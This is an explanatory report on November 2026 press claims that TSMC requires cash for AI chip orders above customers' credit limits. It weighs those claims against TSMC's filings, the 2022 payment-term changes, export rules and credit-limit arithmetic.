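# TSMC's reported demand for cash on AI chip orders above customers' credit limits

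## How AI chips are ordered from TSMC and paid for

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips other firms design. On 16 November 2026 Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reported, citing industry sources, that TSMC sets each customer a credit limit, wants cash for any part of an order above that limit, and makes some customers pay before production to reserve capacity. The Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网) relayed the account the same day in *台积电调整产能分配机制 客户财务健康度成硬指标* (2026).

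Such terms would apply only to TSMC's own customers, and many companies that spend heavily on AI hardware are not among them. A cloud company can buy AI servers without ever being billed by TSMC, which instead bills the company further up the supply chain that ordered the chips.

### From a design to a data center

Engineers often need two years or more to produce the design files for an AI chip. The designing company pays for their salaries, the design software and the licenses for ready-made blocks of circuitry. It then sends the finished layout to TSMC, which makes the photomasks, the plates used to print the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Whoever ordered the chip normally pays a one-off charge for the masks and first test wafers. TSMC's 2025 annual report lists masks, chip stacking and packaging alongside wafer production, so a customer can buy most of the steps from one supplier.

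AI chips are made on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimeters across that each hold several dozen of the largest AI chips. A wafer made with the most advanced technology spends months in the factory, and TSMC carries the cost during that time. This cost appears in TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), where NT$283.9 billion of the NT$385.5 billion in inventories (about US$12 billion) was work in process and only NT$35.3 billion was finished goods. Finished goods are a small share because TSMC makes chips to order and a chip made for one customer is of no use to another.

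The next step is advanced packaging, which places the AI processor close to the large amount of memory it needs. In the most common method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Other manufacturers make the memory, and the company that ordered the chip usually pays for it separately. TSMC does much of the packaging itself, and this work brought in slightly more than 10% of its 2025 revenue, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the January 2026 results call. Outside assembly and test firms do some of the packaging and much of the testing.

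The tested processors then go to a server manufacturer, which mounts them on boards, adds networking, power and cooling, and ships complete racks. The data center's operator pays for the racks, owns them for their working life, and earns the money back by renting out computing power or using it for its own products. Cash moves from the operator to the server maker, then to the chip's seller and finally to TSMC, but a company in the middle may have to pay its supplier well before its own customer pays.

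### Who TSMC's customers are

Three kinds of company order AI chips from TSMC. Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing power, normally do not. They usually borrow heavily to buy their hardware.

| Buyer | What it owes TSMC | Who takes the finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip company with its own product (Nvidia, AMD) | Payment for everything it orders | Many server makers and cloud companies |
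| ASIC designer (Broadcom, MediaTek, GUC, Alchip) | Payment for what it orders on a client's behalf | The one client that commissioned the chip |
| Cloud company ordering directly | Payment for its own chips | Its own data centers |
| Neocloud | Normally nothing | It buys complete servers from others |

Nvidia designs its processors, orders them in its own name and sells them under its own brand. It bears the loss if it orders too many, but it can sell the same chip to many buyers and set its own terms. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia demanded full payment up front from Chinese buyers of its H200 chip, with no right to cancel or claim a refund. When customers pay before shipment, Nvidia can use their money to pay TSMC. Those terms were unusually strict, for a market where regulators might have blocked the shipments, so they are a poor guide to how Nvidia treats its large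 American buyers.

Custom chips involve an ASIC designer, a firm that designs application-specific integrated circuits for a client. The client is typically a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The client decides what the chip should do, and the designer turns that into a layout TSMC can manufacture. Often the designer also orders the wafers, arranges packaging and testing, and sells the finished chips to the client. Industry sources cited by 东方财富网 say the difficulty is that the designer owes TSMC once the wafers are done but collects from its client only after packaging and final delivery. Contracts differ, and a client may take over some of the payments. If it doesn't, the designer owes TSMC the whole bill, despite being fairly small compared with TSMC and the client.

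Broadcom, an American company, is far larger than the three Taiwanese designers and can more easily finance such bills. MediaTek is best known for phone processors. TSMC held 35% of Global Unichip (GUC) at the end of June. The Taiwanese firms are small customers by TSMC's standards, though coverage of the November report focuses on them. All customers headquartered in Taiwan, across every type of chip, accounted for about 6% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 76% for those headquartered in the United States.

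A cloud company with enough engineers can order from TSMC directly, either without the middle firm or by paying it only for design work. The cloud company saves the middle firm's margin on the wafers, and TSMC is owed money by a company with a much stronger balance sheet. It is hard to tell how much of TSMC's business comes this way, because its accounts split revenue by product, region, end use and manufacturing generation, and none of those splits separates a hyperscaler's direct order from one that Broadcom placed for it. The same hyperscaler may well use every route at once. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean report on TSMC's October results, explains that data center spending by the big technology companies reaches TSMC partly through orders for accelerators from firms like Nvidia and AMD, and partly through chips the technology companies design themselves.

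Neoclouds are one step further removed from TSMC. They don't design chips, so they buy servers, mostly with Nvidia processors already installed. TSMC doesn't invoice them and has no reason to give them a credit limit. 东方财富网 discusses cloud companies, including neoclouds, as TSMC's "customers' customers". If a neocloud fails to pay, its lenders, its server supplier or the chip company would take the first loss. TSMC would be affected later, through a smaller order or a customer with less cash.

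### Trade credit and TSMC's normal terms

In most sales between companies, the seller delivers the goods, sends an invoice and waits for payment. This arrangement, called trade credit, is in effect a loan from the seller to the buyer. The unpaid invoice is a debt for the buyer and a receivable for the seller, and the payment terms set how long the buyer has to pay. Trade credit usually carries no interest and often requires no collateral, so a buyer's bankruptcy can leave the seller with an invoice worth a fraction of its face value. Cash in advance removes that risk, but the buyer is then in effect lending to the seller until delivery.

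Under TSMC's published ordinary terms, customers "in principle" have until either 30 days after the invoice date or 15 days after the end of the month in which TSMC issued the invoice. The two formulas allow about the same time on average, but the due dates for a particular invoice can differ. For example, an invoice dated 1 June would be due on 1 July under the first formula and 15 July under the second, while one dated 30 June would be due on 30 July under the first and 15 July under the second. TSMC gave the same terms in its full-year accounts for 2025.

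There have been leaks about these terms before. In June 2022, SemiMedia's *TSMC shortens payment terms* (2022) relayed reports that TSMC would cut the payment period from 30 days to 15 from January 2023. Liu and Shen's *TSMC tightening up payment terms*, also citing industry sources, said the motive was better cash flow and greater stability. Yet TSMC's accounts still list the 30-day term. The change may have applied only to some customers, or the "15 days" may have meant the 15 days after month-end. A report from industry sources about TSMC's terms can therefore be partly right and still not match what the company publishes, and this may also be true of the November 2026 report.

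At the end of June 2026, customers owed TSMC NT$435.8 billion, or about US$13.7 billion at the exchange rate the company assumed in its October guidance. That was 87% more than a year earlier, while quarterly revenue had grown by 36%. A likelier explanation for the difference than late payment is that more of the quarter's invoices went out in its final weeks. The overdue amount fell from NT$14.3 billion to NT$12.3 billion, and all but NT$1,000 (roughly US$30) of that was less than a month late.

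TSMC's customers pay nearly on time, so the remaining risk is concentration. Ten customers owed 84% of the total owed to TSMC, and most of it was not covered by collateral or a guarantee. TSMC has arranged to sell some receivables to a bank that then bears the risk of non-payment, but it classed only NT$10.1 billion of receivables as available for sale.

On the October 2026 results call, transcribed in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, TSMC's finance chief put inventory at 82 days and receivables at 28. Together, these suggest that TSMC waits roughly 110 days between spending money on an average order and collecting it, before counting the time it takes to pay its own suppliers. TSMC held NT$4 trillion in cash and securities at the end of September, and its operations brought in about NT$920 billion that quarter, twice what it spent on factories and equipment. It would therefore have little need to tighten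 terms merely to raise cash, so concern about defaults or a wish to ration scarce capacity is a more likely motive.

### The shortage behind the terms

A seller can insist on strict terms only if its buyers have no better alternative, and buyers of advanced chips mostly have none. Foundries label each manufacturing generation in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer and denser technology. Generations of 7 nanometers and below made up 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the 3-nanometer generation alone made up 33%. High-performance computing, the category that contains AI chips, was 68% of all revenue. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the October call that nearly every AI company works with TSMC (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

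Wei also said the gap between demand and supply was still large. He said customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. According to 박's account of the same call, however, the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after allowing for customers' finances and the power available to data centers.

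Few public figures exist for the size of the gap. According to a JPMorgan report from November 2025, relayed in Fudzilla's *TSMC squeezes chip supply as AI giants fight for N3 capacity* (2025), Nvidia had asked TSMC to raise 3-nanometer output to 160,000 wafers a month. TSMC was unlikely to exceed 140,000 to 145,000 by the end of 2026, about a tenth less than Nvidia wanted. This estimate is a year old and second-hand, so it should not carry much weight.

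TSMC's expansion plans are better evidence, because it is paying for them. It expects revenue in US dollars to grow by about 44% in 2026. 박 reports that its total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, so most of that revenue growth has to come from higher wafer prices and fuller use of its factories. The company kept its 2026 investment budget at US$60 billion to US$64 billion and, according to 张's transcript, has nearly 20 factories under construction. It plans to more than double annual capacity for its 2-nanometer family in 2027. The shortage at 3 nanometers will ease more slowly. One new plant in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and a second in Arizona in the third quarter, but another Tainan plant, announced in October, will not start until the first half of 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometer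 equipment to make 3-nanometer chips.

Customers had faced tight supply since the start of the year. In January, TechNode's *TSMC slows launch of new 3nm projects encourages clients to consider 2nm* (2026) cited chipmakers who said that TSMC had paused new 3-nanometer projects and raised its prices. By March, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* (2026), long-standing customers were getting priority. Packaging is also in short supply. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, summarized a late-October *Commercial Times* story that said packaging prices would rise by 10% to 20%. These press reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are all consistent with TSMC's spending.

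The shortage has limits, since Wei said on the October call that rising component prices were still putting pressure on consumer and price-sensitive markets, and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 as a result. In January, TSMC's management called its own wafer output the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electricity. *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that by June Wei was also listing power, equipment and upstream suppliers as bottlenecks. A chip stored until a data center gets its power connection earns nothing, even though someone has already paid for it or still owes money for it.

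TSMC has kept its leverage so far. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that, according to supply chain sources, the most consequential message of the October call was how openly the company now asserts its bargaining power. A customer that rejects its terms at 3 nanometers would have to redesign the chip for another manufacturer's process and would lose its place in the queue.

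## What was reported in November 2026, and what is confirmed

The accounts of TSMC's credit terms that circulated in November 2026 all seem to come from one newspaper article, which cited unnamed industry sources. TSMC's statements and filings support parts of the article, but the article is still the only source for its central claim, that customers must pay cash for any amount above their credit limits.

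### How the story spread

Cailian Press, a Chinese financial newswire, published the earliest known summary of the *Commercial Times* report at 14:28 on Monday 16 November, in one paragraph that credited the newspaper. At 17:14 its sister publication *STAR Market Daily* published a much longer piece, which Eastmoney (东方财富网) republished. Both paraphrase the newspaper's report, so a nuance in either may not come from the original.

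The story also appeared on the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技), where English-language coverage picked it up. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (Skye Jacobs, 20 November 2026) attributes the news about credit terms to Kuai Keji and its industry sources rather than to the *Commercial Times*. It does link to the newspaper's 17 November story for the news about wafer prices.

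Four days later, Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged*, wrote that the reports had surfaced between 18 and 20 November and that Kuai Keji had carried them first. The two reports that relayed the story on 16 November contradict those dates, and both name the *Commercial Times* as the origin. Anyone tracing the story back from TechSpot could easily make this mistake, because TechSpot credits Kuai Keji and no earlier source.

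Kuai Keji's version, as TechSpot retold it, lists the same factors in the same order as the reports that relayed the story on 16 November, so it is unlikely to have separate sources. The five outlets' reports therefore may not be five independent confirmations.

The wording also changed between reports. The Chinese relays list a "historical loss rate", meaning the share of money owed that the seller failed to collect in the past. TechSpot changed this to past defaults, and Faisal changed it to payment history. A customer can pay late for years without causing a loss, so a reader of Faisal's version would get a different idea of what TSMC looks at.

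### The claims, one by one

The table sets the claims in the two relays of 16 November beside the closest thing TSMC has said or filed.

| Reported claim | TSMC's own statements |
|---|---|
| TSMC sets each customer a credit limit, starting from its balance sheet | It has procedures to manage credit risk, but its note on receivables contains no limits |
| It considers past losses, competitiveness and business outlook, and estimates expected credit losses by level of risk | It uses almost the same list to calculate an accounting allowance |
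| A customer whose order exceeds the limit must pay cash | No known statement |
| Some customers pay first to reserve capacity | Confirmed in its accounts |
| It looks at customers' finances and at data center construction | Its chairman has described both as part of capacity planning |

The relays list the same factors and grading by risk as the notes to TSMC's June 2026 accounts. In those notes, TSMC explains that it estimates credit losses by level of risk, using "historical loss ratios and customers' financial conditions, competitiveness and business outlook". But TSMC uses this method in the accounts to calculate a loss allowance, an estimate of how much of the money customers already owe will never be paid. It deducts the allowance from its receivables, which affects reported profit but does not directly affect how much a customer may order.

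The resemblance has at least two possible explanations. The newspaper's sources may have described an internal rating system that TSMC uses for both the allowance and credit limits, which would be sensible. Or someone may have added language from the published accounts to a less detailed tip about limits. The resemblance fits either explanation, so it isn't independent evidence that the limits exist.

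The accounts also give no sign that TSMC had become more worried about its customers by mid-year. At the end of June, its allowance for unpaid bills was NT$608 million on NT$426 billion of receivables, or about 0.14%, down from about 0.18% a year earlier. If TSMC tightened its terms because it feared defaults, that fear either grew after June or concerned future orders, which the allowance doesn't cover.

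The claim about prepayment is much better supported. At the end of June, TSMC held NT$234.2 billion that customers had paid to retain capacity, compared with NT$221.9 billion a year earlier, so customers do prepay and were already doing so before the November reports.

TSMC's interest in data centers also predates November. According to STAR Market Daily, Wei told investors on a results call that TSMC considers cloud companies' capital spending and finances, as well as the supply of power and components, when it plans capacity. He added that TSMC sends staff to the United States to check on data center construction. The same article cites a 15 October note from the brokerage CLSA, in which TSMC described checking with its customers' customers.

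Wei's remarks support the claim that TSMC checks customers' finances and data center construction when planning how much capacity to build. The claim that it also ranks individual customers by these checks comes from the press, though it is plausible in a shortage. Cailian Press reported in the text of its flash that TSMC had added the checks to its assessment of demand, although the headline already tied the supply of capacity to credit limits. Less than three hours later, STAR Market Daily described the same checks as a basis for allocating capacity among customers.

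### Three details that the retellings blur

Cailian Press reported in a news flash that a customer whose order exceeds its credit limit must provide additional cash to pay for it, but gave no date for the payment. The Chinese word for "first" appears only in the next sentence, which is about customers who pay to reserve capacity. English versions combined the two statements. Faisal put the words "cash up front" above the passage on credit limits. TechSpot's headline described customers paying in advance, although the line beneath it mentioned only cash for the difference.

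It is unclear from the reports when TSMC wants the cash, and the timing may vary by customer. Payment must be due between the order and the shipment, because letting a customer pay after delivery for the part of an order above its credit limit would be giving it more credit. A customer that pays on shipment gives up only the usual 30 days or so of credit, whereas one that pays with the order also finances the months the wafers spend in production.

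It is also unclear when the system began. The Cailian Press headline used a verb meaning "plans to", while STAR Market Daily wrote that TSMC had "already" set up a credit assessment system. Neither gave a starting date. By 24 November, Faisal reported that TSMC "has begun" setting limits.

TSMC's credit limits seem more likely to predate the 2026 reports than to be new. TSMC sells on credit to customers around the world, and a company that does so would normally cap what each of them can owe. In 2026, orders may have grown large enough to reach those caps. A designer whose AI business doubles in a year while its balance sheet grows slowly will reach a limit that its earlier orders stayed under. To the designer, this would feel like a new policy even if TSMC hadn't changed its rules. It would also explain how industry sources could truthfully describe a tightening that TSMC never announced.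 This is an inference from how trade credit usually works, and TSMC may have lowered some limits as well.

The relayed reports of 16 November describe those covered only as customers and "each company", with no exception for customers outside AI. TechSpot later gave a narrower version. It introduced the credit terms after a passage on GUC and Alchip, and said TSMC was reportedly tightening terms for large custom-chip programs.

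The most natural reading is that every customer has a credit limit but few ever reach it. A maker of car chips with steady orders might never notice its limit. In late 2026, the customers most likely to exceed theirs would be those whose AI orders had grown fastest relative to their finances, so a rule for all customers could look like one only for AI chip companies. Prepayment is different, because the relayed reports explicitly limit it to some customers. Data center progress can matter only for chips going into data centers.

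### The link to Jensen Huang's resignation

The report came out during an upheaval at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports about his personal conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Within days of the resignation, people were connecting it to TSMC's terms.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
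|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigns from Nvidia |
| 16 November | Chinese outlets relay the *Commercial Times* report on TSMC's credit terms |
| 19 November | New US export rules on chips for Chinese customers take effect |
| 20 November | TSMC comments on the export rules |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang |

The fact-checking site Crosscheck examined the connection on 18 November in *Nvidia’s “Circular Financing” and the TSMC Cash Squeeze* (2026). It rated as "Unproven" the claim that, since Huang's departure, TSMC had started demanding cash upfront from AI chip companies whose orders exceeded their credit limits. It rated a companion claim about Nvidia's financial backing of AI startups "Mostly True", and treated both claims separately from the claim that one had caused the other.

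Crosscheck rated the claim "unproven", so it may still be true. The claim also goes beyond the 16 November reports that relayed the story, by adding a starting date, limiting the demand to AI chip companies and making the cash due upfront. The verdict could therefore stand even if the *Commercial Times* had every detail right.

The secondhand reports attribute TSMC's demand to growing concern about circular financing, in which a supplier funds customers who then buy its products. That concern could have shaped TSMC's terms even if Huang had stayed. If Nvidia supports weaker AI companies, the departure of Huang, who was behind that strategy, might make TSMC doubt that the support will last and ask for cash. But guarantees and purchase contracts bind Nvidia whoever runs it.

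The timing makes the link even less likely. Huang resigned on a Thursday and the relayed reports appeared the following Monday, with one full working day in between. In that time TSMC would have had to review its customers' finances, set limits and inform the customers, and the news would have had to reach a reporter. TSMC could conceivably have sent a sudden instruction to a few customers, but a system covering "each company" would have been much harder to set up that quickly. The prepayments and the data center checks were also both in place before Huang left.

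The practice a news story describes may be months or years older than the story. Better evidence of a link to the resignation would be a TSMC letter changing a customer's terms after 12 November, or a source inside either company who gave the resignation as the reason. No such evidence has come to light. Huang's return does not help much to test the link either, because a supplier is unlikely to rewrite its credit terms every time a customer changes its chief executive.

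### TSMC's response, and the separate limits on Chinese orders

TSMC appears to have neither confirmed nor denied the credit report by early December. Faisal noted on 24 November that the company had not confirmed the terms or announced a new policy, although his headline presents the tightening as a fact. Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive, spoke publicly on 23 November, but about whether customers had changed their orders. The company's silence is weak evidence either way, because suppliers seldom discuss what they ask of individual customers and a denial might oblige TSMC to explain its actual terms.

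On 20 November TSMC told Reuters by e-mail that it doesn't comment on market rumours. The full story in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), makes clear that Reuters had asked about China, so TSMC was not responding to the report about credit limits. In the same e-mail, TSMC promised to comply with new rules from the US Commerce Department.

Those rules took effect on 19 November. Until then, TSMC could make certain Chinese-designed chips without an individual export license if it checked their computing power and other technical features and found that they fell outside US controls. It can no longer rely on such checks for the affected customers, whose advanced chips now count as controlled unless an exception applies. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had ordered affected work at 16 nanometers and below to stop unless the customer obtained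 a license. They said Chinese designers would generally have to use the older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

The rules apply to much more than AI chips. The 16- and 14-nanometer generations are about a decade old, and *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) listed smartphone, television and automotive chips among the products at risk. Customers headquartered in China provided about 6% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, roughly the same share as those headquartered in Taiwan.

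In both stories, TSMC refuses or delays work for some customers and asks more questions about who is behind an order. The export rules depend on a customer's nationality and the type of chip, so a Chinese company with plenty of cash still needs a license, whereas a customer can meet the reported credit terms if it has the money. MediaTek, for example, is on the US government's list of approved chip designers, according to The Straits Times, but coverage of the credit report describes it as one of the firms raising funds to pay for their orders.

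The reported credit rules and the new export guidance can both apply to a single order. TSMC's export guidance covers orders that Chinese companies place through subsidiaries or intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, and calls for closer checks on parent companies, major shareholders and packaging providers. A Taiwanese ASIC designer working for a Chinese client could face questions about its client's identity as well as its own credit. If such a designer reports a delay in getting capacity after 19 November, it won't be possible to tell from the delay alone which set of rules caused it.

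## How a credit limit works and what happens above it

A credit limit is the most that a seller will let one customer owe it at any time. It applies only to unpaid bills, so a customer can buy far more than its limit over a year if it keeps paying off old bills. Under the terms the *Commercial Times* reported, which Crosscheck rated unproven, TSMC would still accept an order that takes a customer past its limit but would want cash for the excess.

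News coverage often groups credit limits with other changes that cost customers money. TechSpot, for example, covered the credit terms in the same article as wafer price rises of up to 20%, which Taiwanese chip designers expect from the first quarter of 2027. The table shows how four such changes would affect an imaginary customer that buys $100 million of wafers a month and has 30 days to pay, so it owes about $100 million at any time.

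| Change | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|
| Payment deadline cut from 30 days to 15 | It buys as much as before but has to find about $50 million once, because it pays half a month sooner |
| Prices raised by 10% | It pays $10 million more every month |
| Orders capped at $80 million a month | It can't buy the other $20 million of wafers, however much cash it has |
| Credit limit set at $80 million | It can still buy everything, but pays for $20 million of each month's wafers before delivery |

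Only the price rise makes the wafers more expensive. A shorter payment deadline or a lower credit limit makes the customer pay sooner, which costs it the interest on that money. But a customer that can't raise the cash has to order less, so a credit limit can act as a cap on orders for a financially weak company.

A seller can also raise prices only on additional orders. In June 2022, SemiMedia relayed reports that TSMC would charge chip designers 10% more for any wafers they added to that year's orders. A credit limit also affects the last wafers a customer orders, but it changes when the customer pays rather than how much.

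### From the risk of default to a limit

Sellers and banks commonly start from the expected credit loss, the average amount they would lose over many customers like this one:

expected credit loss = probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed

The share lost is usually below 100% because creditors recover something when a company fails. A seller that has decided how much expected loss it will tolerate from one customer can rearrange the formula to get a limit:

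credit limit = tolerated loss ÷ (probability of default × share lost on default)

TSMC has not published any of these inputs for its customers, so the numbers here are illustrations. Suppose it has two customers, accepts an expected loss of $6 million a year from each, and would lose 60% of the debt if either defaulted. If the first has a 2% chance of defaulting within the year, each dollar it owes carries an expected loss of 1.2 cents, so its credit limit is $500 million. The second could be the same size and order the same chips, but if its chance of default is 10%, the expected loss is 6 cents per dollar and its limit is $100 million.

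The $6 million is an average of two outcomes. TSMC would lose nothing if the customer with the $500 million limit survived, and $300 million if the customer failed while owing the full amount. A bank with thousands of borrowers can rely on the average, but TSMC's risk is concentrated in far fewer customers. At the end of June 2026, the ten customers that owed it the most owed an average of NT$36.6 billion, or about US$1.1 billion at the exchange rate TSMC (2026) used for that date.

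Losing 60% of an average debt of that size would have cost TSMC about 3% of its second-quarter operating profit, which it could easily absorb. The largest customers presumably owe much more than the average, but most are very strong companies. A seller in this position might still set a fixed cap on its loss from any one customer's failure, in addition to the formula's limit.

### An order that goes over the limit

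If the customer with the $500 million limit already owes $350 million, it has $150 million of credit left. If it then places a $400 million order, it can put $150 million on credit and needs cash for the remaining $250 million.

Each dollar a customer pays on old bills frees a dollar of credit. If the customer first paid $200 million of what it owed, it would have $350 million of credit available and would need cash for only $50 million of the new order. It would still pay $250 million in total, but $200 million of that would go to bills it had to pay anyway.

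The timing of TSMC's check therefore matters. Advanced wafers take months to make, while customers normally have about a month to pay a bill. By the time TSMC ships the new wafers, the customer should have paid off the whole $350 million. If TSMC counted only unpaid bills, and checked them against the limit only at shipment, the $400 million order would fit without extra cash, provided the customer had bought little else in the meantime.

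TSMC has a reason to count both unpaid bills and unfinished wafers against a customer's credit limit. The customer doesn't yet owe money for an unfinished wafer, but TSMC can't sell it to anyone else if the customer fails. Suppose production takes three months and TSMC counts unfinished wafers at full price. A customer that buys $125 million of wafers a month then has $375 million in production and $125 million in unpaid bills, which uses up its $500 million limit. If only unpaid bills counted, the same customer could buy $500 million a month.

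The press reports don't make clear which method TSMC uses. Cailian Press wrote that a customer must provide extra cash if its order exceeds the limit. Taken literally, this means TSMC would compare the $400 million order with the $500 million limit and ask for nothing, so a customer could run up any amount of debt through a series of orders that were each below the limit. Sellers normally compare the limit with everything a customer owes, which is probably what the newspaper's sources meant.

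A healthy company can exceed its credit limit just by growing. For example, a customer with a $500 million limit might buy $300 million of wafers a month and pay each bill on time, after 30 days. If its purchases grow by 10% every month, it will owe $531 million after six months. Its balance sheet may have barely changed, because it earns a profit on the extra chips only after selling them.

A customer's debt to TSMC can rise quickly. GUC, the ASIC designer partly owned by TSMC, owed it NT$1.05 billion at the end of June 2025, NT$1.65 billion at the end of that year and NT$3.64 billion (about US$114 million) at the end of June 2026. TSMC says it gives related companies much the same prices and payment terms as its other customers. The accounts don't indicate that GUC reached a limit, but if TSMC had set one in mid-2025 at three times what GUC then owed, GUC would have passed it within a year.

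### How the reported factors fit the formula

According to Chinese outlets that relayed the November report, TSMC starts with a customer's balance sheet and also considers past losses, competitiveness and business outlook. These factors would help it estimate the two risk terms in the formula. The amount owed comes from the customer's orders.

A company with plenty of cash and little debt is less likely to default, and its suppliers are more likely to be repaid if it does. Suppliers without collateral usually rank behind secured lenders in a bankruptcy, so a chip designer that borrows against its assets to pay for wafers may become a worse risk for TSMC, even though the loan lets it pay its bills today. Raising the money by selling new shares doesn't have this drawback, because shareholders are repaid after suppliers.

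Past losses reflect both the probability of default and the share of the debt lost, without separating them. If a seller failed to collect 0.1% of what a group of customers owed, one debt in a thousand may have become worthless, or one in five hundred may have lost half its value. TSMC's records of changes in its loss allowance show no write-offs in 2022, 2023 or the first halves of 2025 and 2026. A history with almost no losses does little to distinguish safe customers from risky ones, so TSMC probably relies mostly on the other factors.

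A chip designer's competitiveness mainly affects its probability of default beyond the next few months. A designer with one large client could lose most of its revenue if that client chose a rival for the next generation of its chip. Competitiveness may also reduce the share of the debt lost in a default, since another company might buy a failing designer that had good engineers and working designs.

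Good business prospects make a customer less likely to default, which supports a higher credit limit. They also lead the customer to order more, so the amount it owes rises before its revenue arrives. The supplier's total risk from a chip designer can therefore grow even as the risk per dollar of credit falls.

### What IFRS 9 requires

IFRS 9, an international accounting standard that took effect in 2018, requires companies that follow it to estimate expected losses whether or not they set credit limits. A company must set aside an allowance from the start, even for a customer that has never paid late. Under the previous standard, it recorded a loss only when it had evidence that a debt had gone bad.

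The allowance for ordinary unpaid customer bills must cover the losses the company expects over the whole life of each bill. The estimate must weigh possible outcomes by their probability and draw on past experience, current conditions and reasonable forecasts. A company may sort its customers into groups and apply one loss rate to each, which is roughly what TSMC does. TSMC also sets aside the full amount of any bill that is more than 90 days late and has no collateral or guarantee.

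The factors in the November report match these requirements closely. Past losses count as past experience, the balance sheet as current conditions, and competitiveness and outlook as forecasts. Any company applying IFRS 9 would need a similar list. But IFRS 9 doesn't require a company to set credit limits or demand cash.

An allowance is also much smaller than the expected loss a seller would use to set a limit. The customer in the example has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, but only about a 0.17% chance of defaulting in the month before its current bills fall due. If it owed $500 million and TSMC would lose 60% of that in a default, the allowance would be about $500,000, or 0.1% of the debt. The expected loss used to set the limit is larger, at $6 million, because it covers a full year in which the customer keeps replacing the bills it pays with new ones and so always owes about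 $500 million. TSMC's actual allowance in June 2026 was about 0.14% of its receivables, close to the figure in the example. TSMC could therefore have a low allowance even if some customers find their limits tight.

### Whether the policy is new

The list of factors is at least three years old. In its accounts for 2023, TSMC said it sorted customers into risk groups based on past experience and on their finances, industry, competitive advantages and prospects. That part of the November report could therefore be true even if TSMC changed nothing in 2026.

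TSMC's accounts also show how its customers' debts have changed since 2022.

| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables, NT$ billion | 229.8 | 201.3 | 279.1 | 435.8 |
| Share overdue | 10.9% | 9.2% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Loss allowance as a share of receivables | 0.15% | 0.27% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| Share owed by the ten largest customers | 82% | 91% | 84% | 84% |

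Customers paid much more punctually in 2026 than in 2022. Heavy invoicing at the end of June 2026 exaggerates the improvement, because a new bill can't be late yet, but the overdue amount also halved, from NT$25.0 billion to NT$12.3 billion. TSMC may have enforced its deadlines more strictly, or customers may have feared losing their place in the queue for wafers. At the end of 2022, NT$518 million was more than 30 days late. A year later that figure had fallen to NT$16 million, and TSMC had written nothing off, so it probably collected nearly all the money.

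The allowance was highest relative to receivables at the end of 2023, when the ten largest customers also owed an unusually large share of them. By mid-2026 it had fallen by almost half.

Large cash payments from customers over their limits would probably also show up in TSMC's accounts. When a customer pays for wafers before delivery, TSMC records a contract liability because it owes the customer goods. Contract liabilities were NT$55.9 billion in June 2026, slightly less than the NT$56.8 billion of a year earlier and well below the NT$89.4 billion at the start of 2025. These figures exclude the separate payments customers make to reserve capacity. Cash payments for orders above credit limits were therefore either small or not yet growing by the middle of 2026, unless customers paid on shipment, which would barely show in the accounts. TSMC's accounts for the end of 2026 will be a better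 test because they will cover the weeks around the November report.

TSMC says it limits its exposure to any single bank or bond issuer and adjusts the limit as market conditions and the other party's credit standing change. It uses rating agencies' figures for the probability of default and the share of exposure lost in a default, which are the same inputs as in the formula above. For customers, it mentions only procedures to monitor and manage credit risk, and warns that they may not prevent losses. The bank limits show that TSMC knows the method well, and it would be odd for it not to limit its exposure to chip designers too. But they don't prove that customers have limits, because TSMC manages the two kinds of risk separately.

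### The change in payment terms after 2022

DIGITIMES and other outlets reported a precedent in June 2022, when TSMC was said to be tightening its payment terms from 30 days to 15. The accounts since then support much of that reporting.

In June 2022, TSMC in principle gave customers 30 days to pay, counted from either the invoice date or the end of the month of the invoice (TSMC, 2022). By the end of 2023, the month-end term had become 15 to 30 days, which suggests that TSMC moved some customers to the new terms before others. In the June 2026 accounts it is 15 days. The 30-day term from the invoice date never changed. The sources were therefore right about the number of days and roughly right about the date, but SemiMedia wrote that the new deadline ran from delivery, when it ran from the end of the month.

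Invoices go out on average about 15 days before the end of the month, so customers on month-end terms went from around 45 days of credit to around 30. A customer buying $100 million of wafers a month would owe about $100 million at any time instead of $150 million. It would need $50 million in cash to make the switch, but it would also use $50 million less of any credit limit. A seller can therefore reduce its risk by shortening the payment deadline without changing the limit.

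The reported motive was also different in 2022, when sources in Wccftech's *TSMC Wants Customers To Pay Sooner, Reportedly Plans For Another Price Increase* thought TSMC might need the money for its new factories in the United States, Japan and Taiwan. In 2026 the reported concern was whether customers could pay at all. The reported credit limits fit that concern because they focus on financially weak customers, whereas a company short of cash would want every customer to pay sooner.

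The 2022 episode makes the November report more believable because it shows that TSMC changes its terms without a public announcement and that unnamed sources can learn of the changes first.

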